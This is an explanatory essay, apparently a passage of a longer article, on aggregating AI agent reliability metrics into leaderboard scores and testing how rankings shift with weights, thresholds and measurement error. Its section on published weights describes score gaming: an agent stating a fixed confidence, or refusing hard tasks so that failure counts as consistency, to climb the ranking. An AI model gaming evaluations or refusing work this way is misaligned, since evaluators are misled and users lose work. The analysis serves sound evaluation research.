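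The tables still allow some compensation. A severity of 8 with the lowest occurrence rating gets a low priority whatever the detection rating. Wheeler had proposed a stricter rule that sorts failures by severity first and uses the other ratings only to break ties. A reader of the article objected that this would put a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 for severity, occurrence and detection ahead of one rated 7, 9 and 9. The criticism is fair, because a rule that never lets the other ratings outweigh severity can have engineers work on a rare, easily caught failure before a slightly less severe one that happens every day.

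Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations to see whether the change would create more work. Acting on every high or medium priority required about as many improvements as the common practice of acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Real ratings are unlikely to be spread evenly over the scale, so companies may see a different result. According to Barsalou, SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, still lets companies use either the RPN or the priority method.

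Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI systems using a table that lists causes, warning signs and controls for each type of failure but has no ratings to multiply.

### What thresholds fix and what they break

The older FMEA method had a partial remedy long before the new tables. It required teams to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). This threshold caught cases where it would have been dangerous to let low ratings on the other factors offset a high severity.

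The same approach suits agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum consistency and safety scores before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. High scores on other metrics would not make up for falling below either minimum.

But with thresholds, a small difference in one score can outweigh large differences in the others. With a minimum of 0.60 on each dimension, an agent with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.59 fails, while one with 0.60 on everything passes. Thresholds also tempt people to adjust borderline figures. An FMEA team that must act on any RPN of 100 or more can lower its detection rating from 5 to 4, which reduces the RPN from $4 \times 5 \times 5 = 100$ to $4 \times 5 \times 4 = 80$. In an earlier edition of its standard, SAE International played down RPN thresholds as the main reason for action.

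Measurement error makes the cliff worse, because an agent's test score differs from its true score. Suppose a company accepts violations in at most 5% of tasks and tests each agent on 130 independent runs, the number in the Princeton group's customer-service test. Up to 6 violations keep the observed rate under 5%. If the company wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 5%, it can allow only 2 violations. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule.

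| True violation rate | At most 6 violations | At most 2 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 52% |
| 5% | 52% | 4% |
| 8% | 10% | 0.1% |

Without a margin, one in ten agents with an 8% violation rate passes. With the margin, almost none do, but the company also rejects nearly half of the agents whose true rate is 2%. More runs would reduce both errors. The company could also add a middle category between pass and fail. Agents with two violations or fewer would pass, and those with 12 or more would fail, since so many would be unlikely at a true rate of 5%. The company would test the rest further, under a stopping rule fixed in advance.

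A test of this size can also miss rare disasters, and repeated attempts make this more likely. An agent that causes maximal harm in 1% of tasks has a 27% chance of a result that shows none, which rises to 61% if its vendor can take the test three times and submit the best result. A company should therefore count every attempt, including those on slightly different versions of the agent.

Setting several minimums makes it harder for good agents to pass. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of four minimums, and the errors are independent, it has a 66% chance of meeting all four. This is a reason to set minimums only for metrics where a low score should rule an agent out.

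### Thresholds first, then weights

A buyer can use thresholds to decide which agents are acceptable, and a weighted score to choose among those that pass:

$$C = \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad \text{provided that } \ell_j \ge t_j \text{ for every required metric } j .$$

Here $t_j$ is the minimum for metric $j$, and $\ell_j$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the agent's score on it. For a rate of harm, where lower is better, the upper end of the interval must stay below a maximum.

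Suppose a buyer needs a predictability score of at least 0.70 and sets the pass mark at 0.75 to allow for measurement error. The buyer also wants 95% confidence that high-severity violations happen in no more than 0.5% of tasks, which takes about 600 runs without such a violation. The buyer is considering four agents, none of which has had a high-severity violation in testing.

| Agent | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Upper limit on severe violations | Mean | Result |
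|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 0.80 | Rejected |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5% | 0.80 | Second |
| F | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 2.3% | 0.89 | Needs more testing |
| G | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.5% | 0.82 | First |

A buyer who ranked by the mean alone would choose F, which has had only 130 runs. F may well be the safest of the four, but the buyer doesn't know that yet. Another 470 clean runs would put it in first place. D and E have the same mean, but only E is acceptable.

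Among the systems left after D is rejected, a high score on one metric can still make up for a low score on another, but this does less damage. G beats E because its robustness makes up for slightly lower consistency and predictability, and the buyer has already decided that all of G's scores are good enough. A buyer who uses swing weights should set them after rejecting D, because they depend on the range of scores on each metric, and removing D changes those ranges.

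The buyer must also decide whether safety should still affect the score of an agent that has passed the threshold. If it doesn't, an agent that passes with severe violations in 0.4% of tasks can't raise its score by reducing them to 0.01%, so the score gives its developers no incentive to do so. Counting safety again requires a scale on which that improvement is visible, such as expected financial loss.

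Sometimes no agent passes the thresholds. A weighted average would still rank one first, but a buyer using thresholds would wait, limit what an agent may do, or give the work to people.

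## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

Nobody has shown that one set of weights is right for every use of the Princeton score, so an agent's place means more if it stays the same under other reasonable weights. Agents are numbered here by their place on the leaderboard, with agent 1 in first place. All recalculated figures below use Princeton University's two-decimal scores.

### Pairs that no weights can reverse

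Agent 2 scores 0.84 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness. Agent 4 scores 0.78, 0.80 and 0.94. Agent 2 is at least as good on every dimension and better on two of them, which decision analysts call dominance. As long as no weight is negative, agent 4 can't score higher than agent 2 overall, and it ties only if predictability gets all the weight.

Fifteen agents make 105 pairs, and in 51 of them one agent dominates the other. Ten of those 51 cases depend on a tie in one dimension, which might disappear if the scores had another decimal place. In the remaining 54 pairs, the order depends on the weights.

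This count holds the framework's weights within each dimension fixed. If those weights can also change, agent 4 can beat agent 2, because it scores 0.98 for fault robustness and agent 2 scores 0.95. On the eight separate metrics in the overall score, one agent dominates the other in only 13 pairs.

Checking for dominance also fails to rule out some agents that can never rank first outright. No single agent dominates agent 6, which scores 0.72, 0.82 and 0.96. But adding one third of agent 1's scores to two thirds of agent 3's gives 0.79, 0.82 and 0.96, which is at least as good on every metric. Whatever the weights, the overall score of this mixture lies between those of agents 1 and 3, so at least one of them scores at least as high as agent 6.

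### When first place changes hands

Agent 1 is 0.04 better than agent 2 on predictability, 0.02 worse on consistency and 0.01 worse on robustness. It therefore leads only if

$$4\,w_{\text{pred}} > 2\,w_{\text{con}} + w_{\text{rob}} .$$

If consistency and robustness have equal weights, the order reverses when the weight of predictability falls below about 27%. The default is 33%, so a modest change is enough to reverse the ranking.

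With the default weights, agent 1 leads by only about 0.003. Rounding alone could account for this gap, since each two-decimal score can be off by up to 0.005. The leaderboard's own totals, 0.87 and 0.86, suggest that agent 1 was ahead before rounding, but they don't show by how much.

The next table gives the places of seven agents when one dimension gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each.

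| Agent | 60% consistency | 60% predictability | 60% robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 (tied) | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 (tied) | 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 13 | 15 |

With 60% of the weight on consistency, agent 2 leads agent 1 by 0.854 to 0.848. Agents 7 and 10 tie at 0.760, although agent 7 completes 50.3% of its tasks and agent 10 completes 27.6%. With equal weights, agent 7 leads agent 10 by 0.04.

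These three sets of weights are the extremes if each dimension gets at least 20%. The score is linear in the weights, so an agent that beats another in all three columns also beats it for every set of weights in between. This fixes the order of 88 of the 105 pairs of agents. Agents 1 to 3 always take the first three places, agents 4 to 6 the next three, and agents 7 and 8 the two after that, apart from the tie with agent 10 at one extreme. The order varies more further down, where agent 12 can come anywhere from tenth to last.

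### Drawing weights at random

Checking the extremes shows which orders are possible but not how much of the range supports each one. A method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) measures this by drawing many sets of weights at random. According to *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), Lahdelma and colleagues developed it, starting in 1998, for decisions where the weights are uncertain, incomplete or unknown. It can also allow for errors in the scores. For an agent leaderboard, the steps are:

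1. Choose a plausible range for the weights and draw one set evenly from it.
2. Draw a new sample of tasks from the benchmark, with replacement. Use the same sample for every agent, keep all the runs of each task, and recalculate the metrics.
3. Calculate the overall scores and rank the agents.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and count how often each agent takes each place.

In step 1, drawing three numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum produces too many nearly equal weights. Drawing the numbers from an exponential distribution before dividing avoids this. Multiplying each resulting weight by 0.4 and adding 0.2 gives every dimension at least 20%.

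An agent's rank acceptability index for a given place is the share of draws of weights in which it takes that place. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, which describes the kind of buyer the agent suits. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applied the method to rankings of countries, also describes a pairwise winning index, the share of draws in which one candidate beats another. It notes that an analyst with no information about preferences can draw evenly from all possible weights.

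With only three dimensions and fixed scores, geometry gives the exact shares without any simulation:

| Agent | First place, any weights | Average weights when first (consistency, predictability, robustness) | First place, at least 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 24%, 54%, 22% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 55%, 14%, 32% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 10%, 23%, 67% | 0% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 7%, 6%, 87% | 0% |

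The other eleven agents never come first on their own. Agent 1 beats agent 2 in 53.3% of all possible weightings, so its lead is weak evidence of which one a particular buyer should prefer. A buyer who cares mostly about consistency should probably choose agent 2.

The 47.5% figure depends on the range of weights, so it is not the probability that agent 1 is the best agent. It rises to 67.5% when each dimension gets at least 20% of the weight. The full range includes weights that hardly anyone would choose, such as 90% for robustness, and agent 7 comes first only with such weights. A company that has already done swing weighting could instead draw weights from a range around its own answers.

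### Adding measurement error

The table above treats the scores as exact. Suppose instead that each dimension score has a standard error of 0.02 (an invented figure) and that the errors are independent. With equal weights, agent 1 would then have about a 58% chance of truly being ahead of agent 2 and about a 95% chance of truly being ahead of agent 4.

Resampling whole tasks, as in step 2, also captures the variation between runs. Redrawing the five runs within each task as well would distort outcome consistency. For example, a task with three successes in five runs scores 0.04, but redrawing its runs with replacement raises the score to 0.23 on average, because the redrawn runs are often more lopsided than the originals.

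*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that in an equal-weight average of several benchmarks, most of the sampling error comes from the smallest one. If an evaluator gave equal weight to the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks in the Princeton study, and scores varied similarly on both, the airline tasks would contribute more than six times as much sampling variance as the GAIA tasks.

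*DashArena* (2026) measured how stable rankings become as the number of tasks grows. It ranked eight models on 120 dashboard-building tasks, then ranked them again on random subsets of the tasks. It compared these rankings with the full one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.81 with 25 tasks, which means that nearly three of the 28 pairs of models changed order on average. It was 0.87 with 50 tasks and 0.95 with 100, though a subset of 100 shares most of its tasks with the full set, so the two rankings are bound to be similar.

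Related tasks make the usual error estimates too small. In one test in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the leading model came first in 94.3% of resamples that treated tasks as independent. When the resampling moved all the tasks in a subcategory up or down together, the figure fell to 75.5%. There were only three subcategories, so the second figure is rough, but a drop is likely on a leaderboard with many similar tasks.

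Resampling also can't detect errors from the test setup, because every resample uses the same setup. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that the model gemma4-31b scored 31% and 89% on the same questions under two configurations of the testing software. A thorough test would therefore vary the configuration too. Paruolo and colleagues describe an approach for country indices in which the analyst also varies the combining rule and leaves out individual variables.

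### How much rankings of AI models move

In several recent leaderboards, changing the weights mostly reordered models that were already close. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compared 14 language models using weights learned from human preferences, equal weights and random weights. The rankings under learned and equal weights had a rank correlation of 0.93 or 0.89, depending on the prompt, with only minor changes among the mid-ranked models.

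*FinTrace* (2026) averages nine metrics, and a language model judges six of them, so those six have 67% of the weight. Cutting their share to 50% produced a ranking with a τ of 0.974 against the original and the same top five models. *Skill-Use* (2026), which scores how well models follow written instructions for a skill, varied the weight of its main component from 25% to 75% and also found a stable order. When its evaluators scored the same runs three times, the only models that swapped places had scores within 0.01 of each other.

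Changing the weights can alter some places in a ranking and leave others unchanged. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models stayed at the top under every combined score tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. In *LivingArena* (2026), where models write questions for one another, GPT-5.5 stayed first whether all the weight went to writing questions, all to answering them, or some to each. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview fell from second to fifth as soon as writing questions got 25% of the weight.

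Other rankings changed much more. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well language models imitate survey respondents. Ranking the models on two of the score's five components gave a rank correlation of only 0.50 with the default ranking. Under every set of weights, though, a simple statistical model fitted to the same respondents beat all the language models. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, compared weightings that favoured general, professional or reasoning tasks and found large changes in rank.

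In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) examined seven benchmarks that average scores over several tasks. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order. For the average, this is the same as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of replacement rates across tasks that changed the ranking most.

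Rankings were easier to disturb when the tasks disagreed more about which models were best (correlation 0.96). The search reversed 54% of all model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks disagreed strongly, and 11% on GLUE, whose language tasks are fairly similar. These figures are close to worst cases, because the search could reduce a task to about 1% of its original influence. When every task kept at least half its original influence, the search still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

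A reliability score is likely to be sensitive in the same way, because its designers chose dimensions that measure different things. The reassuring results from 2026 also call for some caution, because the teams that built the leaderboards usually chose the alternative weights themselves, and a high rank correlation can hide the change readers care about most. If the top two of fifteen agents swap places and nothing else moves, τ is still 0.98.

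### Ranking by places instead of scores

A designer can avoid the problem of scale by combining each agent's ranks on the metrics instead of its scores. The simplest method, the Borda count, adds up the ranks, and the agent with the lowest total wins. Doubling every score on a metric doesn't change the result, because the ranks stay the same.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommended combining ranks instead of averaging scores for language benchmarks with metrics on different scales. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, reversing the true order on between two and five tasks was enough to make the average-score ranking mostly wrong, while the ranking from a two-stage Borda count became mostly wrong only at 10 or 11. On three real benchmarks, both methods ranked the same system first, and the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the full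 rankings was between 0.82 and 0.92. The rankings differed more further down. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the system with the third-best average came sixth by Borda count.

Adding up places also weights the metrics in a hidden way, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. On the Princeton dimensions, with ties sharing the average place, agent 3 comes first with a total of 9.5, and agents 1 and 2 tie on 10.5. Agent 3 gains mainly from robustness, where so many agents have nearly the same score that a lead of 0.03 over agent 1 puts it more than five places higher. On consistency, it is 0.05 behind agent 1 but only two and a half places lower.

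The order of two agents can also depend on which other agents are in the comparison. In a list of only agents 1 and 2, agent 2 wins with the lower total, 4 to 5, because it is first on consistency and robustness. Adding agents 3 and 6 pushes agent 2 down to fourth on predictability, because both fall between agents 1 and 2 on that dimension. The totals become 7 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2, so their order reverses even though neither agent's scores have changed.

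This follows from Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, which Zhang and Hardt restate for benchmarks by treating tasks as voters. The theorem covers any method that ranks at least three agents on at least three tasks, uses only each agent's place on each task, and must handle every possible set of rankings. Every such method has at least one of three flaws: it lets one task decide the whole ranking, it can contradict an order on which all tasks agree, or it lets a new agent change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another. On more than half, adding lower-ranked models could move one of the top models by at least half the number of places in the top group.

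*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases where the metrics' rankings fit a common pattern, which would avoid the assumption in Arrow's theorem that any set of rankings can occur. With an ordinary weighted average of fixed 0-to-1 scores, adding an entrant can't change the order of the others, but it can if the scores are standardised across entrants.

The Princeton metrics already share a fixed scale, so I think the Borda count is better here as a check than as a replacement. Its different result for first place is one more sign that the top three agents are very close.

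### Published weights and gaming

When the weights are published, developers can see where they can raise the score with the least effort. The Brier-based score has six times the weight of the metric for the order of actions, so developers will sensibly work on the Brier-based score first, even if their users need the order of actions to improve. Zhang and Hardt add that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones, because points on easy tasks take less effort.

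Some changes that raise an agent's score would make the agent worse. Stating the same confidence after every task would lift the last-ranked agent to seventh place, and it could also put agent 2 first. If agent 2 always stated 79%, its overall score would rise to about 0.875, ahead of agent 1's 0.867, but its confidence would no longer help anyone spot its failures. The overall score would not reflect this loss because only discrimination measures it, and discrimination has no weight.

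Testing random weights wouldn't reveal this trick, because a ranking can be very stable and still reward the wrong thing. The altered agent 2 would beat agent 1 under every set of weights that gives each dimension at least 20%.

Refusing difficult tasks can also raise an agent's score, because constant failure counts as perfect outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in only three of five runs on a tenth of its tasks, refusing those tasks every time adds about 0.011 to its overall score, more than three times the gap between agents 1 and 2. Its accuracy would fall by 6 percentage points, but the score doesn't include accuracy.

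Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, which would create a false sense of security. Hiding the weights would be a poor defence, because anyone with the dimension scores and totals of a few agents can work them out, at least approximately. It is better to show accuracy and discrimination next to the total and to test on tasks that developers haven't seen. *Beyond Arrow* cites more formal work from 2026 by Gordienko and colleagues on how well benchmark rankings withstand training aimed at the benchmark.

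### What a publisher should report

Readers can repeat these tests only if the publisher gives them enough information. A useful minimum would be:

- the weights, grouping and scaling, with the reasons for them and the date when the designers fixed them;
- every metric for every agent to at least three decimals, including metrics with no weight, and preferably the result of every run;
- the correlations between metrics and each metric's variance share;
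- a confidence interval for each score and for the gap between neighbouring agents;
- the range of places each agent can take, and the range of weights behind it;
- the test configuration and the number of versions that each developer submitted.

The intervals for gaps between agents' scores need a separate calculation. All the agents face the same tasks, so a hard sample of tasks lowers every score, and that effect partly cancels out when the scores are compared. The intervals for two agents' individual scores can overlap even when the data clearly favour one agent.

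The Princeton leaderboard already gives all the metric values, and the paper shows error bars of one standard error. The main table has neither intervals nor the range of places each agent could take under different weights, but the range would be easy to add. If each dimension gets at least 20% of the weight, the entry for agent 1 would be "0.87, places 1 to 3", and the entry for agent 12 would be "0.74, places 10 to 15". These ranges cover only the choice of weights, so including measurement error would widen them.

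A publisher could also let readers set their own weights. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers several voting rules for combining results according to users' preferences, and *Plausible but Not Valid* keeps its weights in a file that users can edit. The publisher should still keep a fixed default, because otherwise a vendor could search for weights that favour its own agent and advertise the result. Using the Princeton figures, agent 7's vendor could truthfully claim first place by giving robustness 90% of the weight.
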